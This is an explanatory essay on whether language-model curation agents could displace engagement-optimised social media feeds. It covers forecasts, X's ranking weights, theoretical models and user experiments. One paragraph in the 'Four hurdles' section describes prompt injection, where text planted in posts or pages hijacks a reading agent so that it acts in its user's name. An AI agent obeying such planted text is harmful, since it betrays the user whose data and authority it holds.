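# Could language-model curation agents replace engagement-optimised feeds?

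## The prediction and the terms it uses

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X each open on a feed that a recommender system builds. These feeds are engagement-optimised, meaning that the system ranks posts mainly by how much engagement it predicts each will get from the user. Engagement is measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

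Large language models make another kind of feed possible. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to read documents and follow instructions in ordinary language. Someone could write "long essays on economic history, nothing about celebrity lawsuits", and a model could go through the day's new articles and keep the ones that fit. Tools for searching the web, opening pages and keeping notes turn the model into an agent, which can work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A curation agent is an agent that finds, filters and orders content according to goals its user has stated. Some writers expect curation agents to displace engagement-optimised feeds, though they disagree about how and, to some extent, about what would count as displacement.

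### A forecast from LessWrong

The pseudonymous writer lsusr makes the prediction most bluntly in *LLMs will soon disrupt algorithmic media feeds*, a post that was online by 19 April 2026. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. In the post, lsusr predicts that the disruption will begin with a startup that curates blogs.

lsusr starts from a count. Of the world's ten largest websites, five are media sites, and four of those five (YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X) greet visitors with whatever a machine-learning system expects them to engage with. The fifth is Reddit, which lsusr exempts as not obviously built to maximise attention. The post calls the other four feeds "misaligned", a word AI researchers use for a system whose objective differs from what people want of it. lsusr does not mean that the algorithms work badly. YouTube's recommender is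 good at what its owner set it to do, which is to raise watch time and the rate at which people click on the videos it offers. The trouble is the target. Software that pursues clicks competently will favour ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) and lurid thumbnails, because those get clicks. lsusr compares the product to crack cocaine.

lsusr argues that the existing alternatives do not fill the gap. Sites that rank by votes, such as Hacker News, give every reader the same order. So do personal blogs and edited publications such as Ars Technica, where a person chooses what appears. None of them uses what the individual reader says they want. lsusr draws this contrast a little too sharply. LessWrong, which the post lists among the sites without personalisation, has tried out a customisable feed, and the announcement, *LessWrong Feed*, promises readers an account of how the algorithm chooses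 and a good deal of power to change it. One commenter also pointed to the much older practice of subscribing by hand to chosen authors, channels and newsletters, which is personal and needs no ranking algorithm. The same commenter admitted that subscriptions select almost entirely by who made a thing. A reader cannot, for example, subscribe to a writer's work on housing but not on football.

A language model can act on that kind of request, which is the technical step in the argument. lsusr's example is a user who tells YouTube to stop offering videos about Donald Trump news and finds that the videos stop appearing. The post says YouTube had no feature for this. Software that learns only from clicks has no direct way to take in such a request, but a language model can compare it with a video's title or transcript.

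The remaining steps are commercial:

- Startups will move first, because the large platforms have a conflict of interest. Their present feeds serve their short-term finances, and curation by language model surely costs more to run than the algorithms they already have.
- Long-form writing will come before short video. Anyone who opens YouTube already gets personalised video recommendations, whereas readers of blogs have nothing equivalent (lsusr allows that Substack's home page may be an exception).
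- Once a startup takes off, the incumbents will scramble to copy it.
- Engagement-optimised feeds will survive, but people will think of them as they now think of candy and soda. The language-model feed will be the option that is good for you.

The reasoning about incentives is fairly coherent but thin. The post gives no usage figures, probability or date, so "soon" could mean almost anything. The point about running costs also counts against the prediction, since a startup has to pay the same bills without an established advertising business. lsusr closes by suggesting that the only open question is how long it will take someone to "vibe code" the software, meaning to have an AI write it from a loose description. That treats programming as the main obstacle. Some people who replied to the post pointed instead to the platforms' refusal to let outside software curate their content, and others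 doubted whether stated wishes are the right thing to optimise. lsusr soon commented that some people were already curating their reading with OpenClaw, an agent program that individuals run for themselves. If so, the technical step had already happened by the time of the forecast, but it remained to be shown that anyone could build a business on it large enough to threaten YouTube.

### What a person "wants" to see

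The dispute over stated wishes depends on the differences between three kinds of preference that ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish. A person's declared preferences are what they say they want to see. Their revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want to see; the term comes from economics, where people's choices are treated as evidence of what they value. Their reflective preferences are what they would endorse wanting after thinking about it.

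A reader's revealed, declared and reflective preferences can all differ. Suppose a woman tells her feed that she wants no politics, then opens every headline about a minister's resignation. When asked at the weekend, she says she regrets the hour she spent on the resignation but would have liked to know about the planning vote in her own town. A feed built on her revealed preferences would show her more resignations, while one built on her declared preferences would hide both the resignation and the planning vote. Only a feed built on her reflective preferences would select the planning vote, but these are the hardest of the three to observe because she had not yet reflected when the feed had to choose.

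Curation by declared preferences is the simplest kind to picture, and *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) gives an early and very literal example. The researchers took a transcript in which a user specified what they liked to read and put it into a prompt (the text a model receives as input), along with an article. They then asked the model whether the user would be interested in reading the article. The model had to reply with a number between 0 (definitely not interested) and 1 (definitely interested), making its best guess if it was unsure. Scoring a thousand articles this way and sorting them by score would produce a feed without using any click data.

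The wording of the question affects which preference the model estimates. With "Would the user be interested?", the model estimates something close to the declared preference. With "Would the user be glad, a week later, to have read this?", it would estimate the reflective preference, but with much less information to go on. lsusr's forecast concerns declared preferences throughout, whereas the academic case for curation agents concerns reflective ones.

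### The academic case

*The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024) made that case about eighteen months before lsusr's post. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who directs the MINT Lab at Johns Hopkins University, wrote it with Luke Thorburn, Tian Jin and Luca Belli. A July 2025 revision had a different title, which called for using language models and agents to improve public life online, but the journal *Inquiry* published the paper that September under its original title.

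They make four complaints about current recommenders. The first is surveillance. A company that sells attention by predicting behaviour has a reason to record as much behaviour as it can, because more records improve its predictions. The second is the concentration of power, since a handful of firms govern how a whole society's attention is distributed. The third, "narrow behaviourism", is the closest to lsusr's complaint. The systems treat what people do as the only evidence of what they value, so a click the user regrets counts the same as one the user is glad of. The fourth is that recommenders compromise the user's agency. People can steer such a system only by changing how they behave on it and waiting, and they can seldom find out why an item appeared.

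This list of complaints is longer than lsusr's and sets a stricter test. A startup could satisfy lsusr by ranking blog posts according to its customers' stated goals, while keeping a permanent record of everything those customers read. That would address the behaviourism but not the surveillance. If the startup then grew as large as YouTube, the complaint about power would also apply.

Lazar and colleagues propose a recommender that takes in content from the open web, works out the user's goals in natural language, and presents what matches that user's reflective preferences. They liken setting one up to taking on a human assistant. An assistant who hears "I'm trying to read less about markets and more about medicine" can apply it at once to cases nobody mentioned, whereas an ordinary feed needs months of what they call "training by scrolling". Because the agent keeps a written description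 of the user, the user can ask why something appeared, correct the description, or overrule a particular choice. Lazar and colleagues concede that a model's account of its own reasoning does not yet perfectly match the process that produced its answer. This weakens the explanations more than the corrections, since a user who edits the description can see whether the feed changes.

The paper makes a bolder prediction about platforms than lsusr does. It argues that if everyone had an agent advancing their own interests, platforms would probably "wither away" or change radically. It also describes how agents could displace feeds without blogs or a curation startup. Many companies want language-model agents to become the general interface to computing. If they succeed, the assistant that already handles a person's mail and shopping would also handle recommendations, and the feed would no longer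 be the first thing people open. The paper also warns that a universal intermediary could give technology companies finer control over people's lives than any feed has.

### Four hurdles

The paper names four research problems that must be solved before the proposal could become a working system, and concludes that none looks prohibitive. Some of its replies are stronger than others.

Sourcing means collecting the pool of candidate items from which a feed is chosen. Efficient sourcing seems to favour one enormous index that serves everybody, but whoever ran that index would hold much of the power that the proposal is meant to disperse. Lazar and colleagues reply that the work can be done in stages, with small models on or near the user's device drawing up a rough shortlist and stronger models reordering it. They add that even if a single index proved necessary, it need not take on the other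 jobs that platforms do now. That seems right, but it assumes that the index can access the posts, which is a fair assumption for blogs and a much less safe one for Instagram.

Computation is a problem because language models are still less efficient than conventional recommenders, which engineers have spent two decades making cheap to run. Costs are falling, and the paper predicts that they will approach those of traditional systems within the product life cycle of a new platform. It gives no figure for the current gap, so this prediction is hard to check from the paper alone.

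No one had yet shown that language models could keep a stable picture of one person's values over a long period. The paper cites work by Ramos and colleagues, who found that preference profiles written in plain language performed about as well as matrix factorisation, an established technique that infers a person's taste from patterns across many users' ratings. This is encouraging, but the result is about predicting taste and gives little evidence of whether a model can track what someone would endorse on reflection, as the proposal promises.

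The fourth hurdle is prompt injection, where someone places text in a post or web page so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. The authors accept that no current system is immune. They also accept that a hijacked agent would be dangerous, since it would carry a detailed model of its user and could act in that user's name. They argue that the threat is serious "but not clearly worse than today's status quo", and that research on defences is under way. This comparison does not solve the problem, and a reader who thinks today's feeds merely annoying will find it less persuasive than one who thinks them a danger to democracy.

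Outside the four, the most difficult objection for the paper may be that people like feeds that take no effort. Lazar and colleagues say there is "no easy solution" beyond interfaces that balance the user's input against ease of use. The LessWrong team had the same problem with their customisable feed, although LessWrong's readers are probably more willing than most to adjust software. They report in *LessWrong Feed* that very few users change settings, even when doing so would give them something they like more, so the team still has to choose the defaults. Lazar and colleagues hold that argument cannot settle such questions, and that the decisive test is to build complete systems and evaluate them.

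### Three meanings of "displace"

lsusr and the academic authors both expect the engagement-optimised feed to lose its hold, but "displace" covers at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most demanding is migration, in which people move their time from the platforms' feeds to agents the platforms do not control. This is what "wither away" implies. The posts might still sit on the platforms' servers, but the platforms would no longer decide who sees them. The test would be whether time spent with independent agents replaces time on YouTube and Instagram or adds to it.

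Under adoption, which lsusr expects in the long run, platforms keep their audiences and begin to rank by goals that users state. Adoption can be partial. A platform might let users type "no Trump news", remove those items, and still rank everything else by predicted engagement. Lazar and colleagues foresee platforms taking such partial measures while keeping their data and power. According to the MINT Lab's summary, a companion paper by Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), argues that agents controlled by dominant platforms would increase surveillance and lock-in, the difficulty users have in leaving. Adoption could therefore give lsusr nearly everything the post asks for while leaving two of the academic paper's four complaints unresolved, or making them worse.

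The weakest outcome is coexistence, in which curation agents serve a minority who care enough to set them up, and the old feeds carry on beside them. lsusr's comparison with candy and soda fits this outcome well, since both have kept an enormous market despite their reputation. The choice of blogs as the starting point fits too. lsusr picks blogs because no personalised feed for them exists, so a startup could succeed there without yet taking any time from YouTube.

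lsusr's forecast in fact needs these outcomes to arrive in a certain order. A startup finds its minority, grows until it draws enough people away to frighten the incumbents, and only then do the incumbents adopt. If the startup stays small, the conflict of interest that kept the platforms from moving first is still there, and nothing in the post's argument gives them a reason to move second.

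## How an engagement-optimised feed ranks posts

lsusr's forecast depends on a conflict of interest that comes from the quantity the platforms' ranking software maximises. Most large platforms compute this quantity in broadly the same way. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the easiest to examine because it has published parts of its code, first in 2023 and much more fully in August 2026. According to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the August release includes X's weights for different signals and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. The code still calls for some caution, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, described an earlier 2026 release as "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and several Slashdot readers objected that nobody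 outside X can check whether the published code is the code that runs.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Ranking every post on X for every user would take too long, so the system first selects a smaller pool. In documentation from May 2026, X describes two sources for these posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts for likely matches by turning the user's recent behaviour and each post into lists of numbers and comparing them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

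For each post in the pool, a model then predicts how likely the user is to take each action on a list. The list had ten entries in April 2023 and now has about sixty, including liking, replying, copying the link, following the author, muting and reporting, along with an estimate of how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model is a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) based on Grok, X's language model. It only forecasts behaviour, so using it doesn't make the feed a curation agent.

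Next the system combines the forecasts into one score per post. JOPR lists several adjustments to that score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps 43.75%, so one prolific account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The system may raise one post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives new writers some chance of an audience. A further step balances score against variety to avoid a run of near-identical posts.

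The system filters posts at more than one point. Fortune (2023), summarising Twitter's own account of its first release, mentions checks for authors the user has blocked and for content unsafe for work. In the 2026 code, the system picks 50 posts and shows 35, and the extra 15 replace any that a final visibility check removes. Of that check's rules, 26 do not apply to authors the user follows. The advertising software may then reorder the remaining posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

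### The scoring formula

The step that combines the forecasts is simple arithmetic:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a platform's ranking, often with hundreds of further terms. The paper came out of a one-day workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms, so it draws on practices that companies seldom publish.

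The table illustrates the sum for two posts about a change to housing benefit. One explains who qualifies under the new rules, and the other calls everybody who claims the benefit a scrounger. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's from April 2023, which the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces from X's documentation.

| Action | Weight | Informative post: probability | Adds to score | Provocative post: probability | Adds to score |
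|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 1% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.300 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.191** | | **0.495** |

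The provocative post scores much higher, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the informative one. Most of the difference comes from replies, and the formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. The large negative weights can reverse the ranking. If the chance of negative feedback on the provocative post were 0.9% instead of 0.4%, its score would drop to 0.125 and the informative post would rank higher. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found this somewhat encouraging when the weights were published, because a user can improve the feed by spending a little time marking unwanted posts.

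According to JOPR, the formula applies each weight to the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to the likes or reports the post has already received. Because reports are so rare, their term needs a large weight to have any effect. After the August 2026 release, people divided the new weight for a report (−234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

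X has since changed the weights considerably. In the August code, a reply has a weight of 5. Using that weight in the table, with everything else unchanged, lowers the provocative post's score to 0.155 and the informative post's to 0.148, almost a tie. The company can therefore change much of a feed's character by changing one weight.

In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. X responded by favouring replies between friends, which Bier described as a "15x boost". According to JOPR, the code only quadruples the reply weight, by adding 15 to the usual 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. Bier says ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but the post gave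 no data and Engadget's writer had not noticed a drop.

In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 code, the X user Mick reports that a post labelled as fishing for replies may now get no credit for them, though the final switch for this is missing from the public code. Mick also reports that the weight on "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Engineers can push this kind of feed away from provocation, but users don't get to decide whether they do.

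### Why platforms rank by engagement

Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from accounts the user follows. Several companies have run holdbacks, in which they keep a random group of users on something close to a chronological feed and compare them with everyone else.

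Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich reported in 2022 that users in Twitter's holdback, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In 2020 Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to semi-chronological feeds for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended.

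The Twitter figure counts posts seen and the Meta figures measure time, so they aren't directly comparable. They also don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the comparison group had the full production feed, with its quality filters and many other terms, and the "chronological" groups usually had some filtering of their own. The tests also didn't measure how changing everyone's feed would affect the people who write posts. Still, the results were in the same direction on three services, and the workshop's participants said that such effects last for months or years. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a newer experiment on X, run to study political effects, in which users assigned to the algorithmic feed again engaged more.

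A platform that sells advertising earns money from the posts users see and the time they spend. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, cite this link to explain why engagement ranking has lasted. A company would therefore need a very good reason to give up a fifth of the time its users spend on the platform.

The way companies test changes reinforces the focus on short-term engagement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's goals, such as daily users and revenue, from the measures that decide whether a new feature launches. Launch experiments usually run for one or two weeks and look at clicks, posts seen and quality scores. The company may care whether people still use the product next year, but its engineers need an answer by the end of the month, and short-term engagement is what they can measure in that time. Working out which weights would keep people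 longest is a hard statistical problem, and the workshop found no agreed method.

Some kinds of engagement are better predictors than others of whether people will return. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely for clicks and began ranking for both clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. Workshop participants likewise thought that actions which take effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are better predictors of whether someone will return than a quick tap is.

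### When a longer session is worth less

The holdback results show that engagement ranking serves users well only if people use a product more because they like it more. If they do, a curation agent would have little to fix. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how inferring satisfaction from use goes wrong. Their imaginary platform aims only to make users better off, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it treats a longer session as a sign of a happier user. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest would have been grateful to see the bowl taken away.

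In the model two selves share each user. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. The deliberate self, "system 2", thinks ahead, and its judgement counts as what the user really wants. This is close to a reflective preference. Four quantities govern a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.
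- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item before the deliberate self can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is getting something out of the platform. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user would like to leave but can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*, since the user gains nothing and gives up something better. Adding the phases together gives:

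expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness increases the first quantity and reduces the second. If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self keeps the user off the platform, and both quantities are zero.

For example, suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, and the platform gradually chooses more moreish content.

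| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items per session | Expected net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Down to the fourth row, every change looks to the platform like an improvement because the session gets longer, but its value to the user falls. After that row, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

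Without any moreishness, raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.93 also makes the average session 14 items long, but that session is worth 7 to the user instead of 1. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

Moreish content is often enjoyable on reflection too, and the paper models this by letting *v* rise with *p*. If *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in moreishness, the net value in the example climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 when *p* is 0.5. Engagement and value rise together up to that point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer while net value falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items.

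This theory explains how the two measures can diverge, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often they do. It assumes that every item is an independent draw from the same distribution and that users can accurately forecast what a visit will be worth to them. Giving priority to users' deliberate preferences is also a choice, since one could reasonably consider an hour of silly videos a good hour whatever the viewer says about it later.

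Some evidence suggests that the second phase is real. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (*Before You Scroll Again*, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the analysis included both, session length predicted regret much less strongly. The study is small and relies on self-reports, but it fits the model, in which a long session is harmless until it runs past the point where the deliberate self wanted to stop.

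Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, in this model, an altruistic third party would be in the same position as the platform. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed using only the user's past activity would also end up promoting whatever keeps people scrolling. A curation agent therefore needs some information about the user that doesn't come from clicks, even if it is independent of the platform.

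### An audit of Twitter's feed

To find out whether a real feed departs from what users say they want, researchers have to ask users about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025.

Researchers recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working service. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was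 expressing hostility towards the other political side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Comparing the two feeds person by person matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any feed. In the audit, the ranking added anger beyond what that choice produced. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed ordinarily vary.

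| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other political side | −0.17 |
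| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the feed did not ignore their wishes, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Readers also felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-based feed to leave people less angry, because they thought a company would want its users to return in a good mood. This was the only one of their hypotheses that failed.

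The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, using about the simplest possible ranking by declared preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the person had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to seeing more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content than the engagement-based feed.

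Nearly all of the fall in this feed's partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The fall in hostility was just as lopsided, because users rejected attacks on their own side but kept attacks on their opponents at about the same rate as before. A feed like this could become an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The audit found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement-based one in users' feelings towards either side.

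That result weakens the hope that ranking by stated preferences will reduce political division, but the test was narrow. There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed became much less hostile and no longer gave users extra exposure to their own side. This small rule removed most of the problem, though the participants had not asked for it.

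The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they rated each tweet, whereas an ordinary user would scroll past most of them. It also captured only one moment, so it can't show whether a worse opinion of the other side lasts beyond the session.

Later work on X suggests something similar. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts controlled by language models in the weeks after the 2024 American election, and found more toxic and polarising posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked 715 users about their personal values, such as humility and hedonism, instead of individual posts. It found that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed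 with a user's values than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The study's first author, Ziv Epstein, told 404 Media that it was observational, and Bier replied that the finding was out of date because of the change to reply weights.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the CHI 2026 paper, tested feeds in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see expressed and software ranked posts accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the feeds matched users' own values and differed greatly from engagement-driven ones. Epstein, whose team has also released a browser extension that reorders feeds by declared values, concedes that such feeds could echo personal taste, the same risk that the Twitter audit found.

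### Surveys and quality signals

Platforms don't rank by engagement alone. They also use quality signals, which are scores that are the same for every viewer, such as a post's clickbait rating or its source's trustworthiness. Chronological feeds drop these signals along with the rest of the ranking. When Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's holdback saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a feed that serves its users well.

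Using quality signals to rank posts can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues give two cases. Facebook switched off some of its quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but by three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would have favoured the ranking that later produced less engagement.

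Platforms also ask people directly what they value, and were using the answers to rank posts on a large scale years before anyone proposed a curation agent. Facebook has asked whether a post was "worth your time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. Since few people answer, the companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered and use the predictions in the ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts and cut views of misinformation by 12%.

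Predicting users' survey answers takes only limited account of what they want. One platform reported that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. Participants had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" brought significantly different answers. The platform chooses the question, and users can't add one of their own. They can use controls such as "see less like this", but few do.

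The evidence that surveys help retention is also weaker than the evidence for quality signals. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, and that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the point, and some of them work for LinkedIn and Pinterest, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

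Retention is a better target than session length. The model of the two selves suggests this is because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. But retention is still a coarse measure. In the worked example, the user whose sessions are worth 1 comes back as reliably as the user whose sessions are worth 5. Ranking for retention therefore gives a platform a reason to keep sessions good enough that the first user doesn't leave, but no reason to raise their value from 1 to 5.

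## Experiments on whether feed ranking harms users

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues measured only readers' immediate reactions, so it could not show whether an engagement-optimised feed leaves people unhappier or more hostile weeks later. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds and question them later.

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed. In some, researchers paid people to leave a platform, which removed the ranking along with friends' photographs, advertisements and everything else. In others, they gave people a chronological feed, which compares two ways of ordering posts. In the newest experiments, they used software to recognise particular kinds of post and move, hide or add them, while the platform's own ranking supplied the rest of the feed.

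The results support a narrower criticism than lsusr's comparison with crack cocaine. The posts a feed shows can make people angrier while they scroll, and can slightly shift their political opinions and their feelings about opponents. None of these experiments shows that engagement ranking, as distinct from using the platform, lowers wellbeing, and in one of them hiding toxic posts made people feel worse.

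### Paying people to leave

The largest experiment on leaving social media took place before the 2020 American presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, received $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups were paid to deactivate, everyone knew the study was about deactivation. This reduced the risk that one group would report feeling better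 simply because it thought the researchers expected it.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to above 52.4% of people. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result missed the preregistered threshold after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training.

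The effects may be larger in some groups than on average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so these results need to be confirmed in further studies.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of ranking. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. For those who left Instagram, total app time hardly changed. The time went to TikTok, YouTube, Twitter, Snapchat and web browsers, among other things, so people largely exchanged one ranked feed for others. If they felt better, it may have been because they escaped something particular to Facebook, such as unflattering comparisons with people they knew from school, whose posts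 would also appear in a chronological feed.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and every participant was willing to give up the platform for $25 a week, so the sample probably leaves out the people who would find it hardest to leave.

### Hiding the toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, that hiding insults and sneering left people who stayed on social media worse off. This is evidence against the view that such content is what makes social media unpleasant.

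The main analysis covers 664 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer with a browser extension the researchers had built. The extension passed each post and comment to Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective estimates what share of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. For participants in the treatment groups, the extension hid anything with an estimated share above a third, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. Toxic material fell from 7.75% to 0.05% of what people saw.

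After six weeks, the treated participants scored 0.15 standard deviations worse than the comparison group on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. About 31% of the sample had at least moderate symptoms of either condition at the start, and the filter raised that share by 12.1 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, but this estimate uses only the second of the study's two waves because the first wave's six-week survey did not include the question. Adding the available first-wave data reduces the estimate to 0.21.

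For half of the comparison group, the extension hid posts at random, at about the same rate as in the treatment group, and this had no significant effect on mental health. Treated participants were also no more likely than others to report that their social media had changed. So neither simply having posts hidden nor awareness of the treatment seems to explain the result.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from those around them. People still learn about a cousin from the cousin's rude post about the election. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from pages and public figures. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users tend to follow topics instead of friends, and for political independents, while Democrats and Republicans both got worse. These comparisons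 are only suggestive, because the experiment did not assign people to these groups at random.

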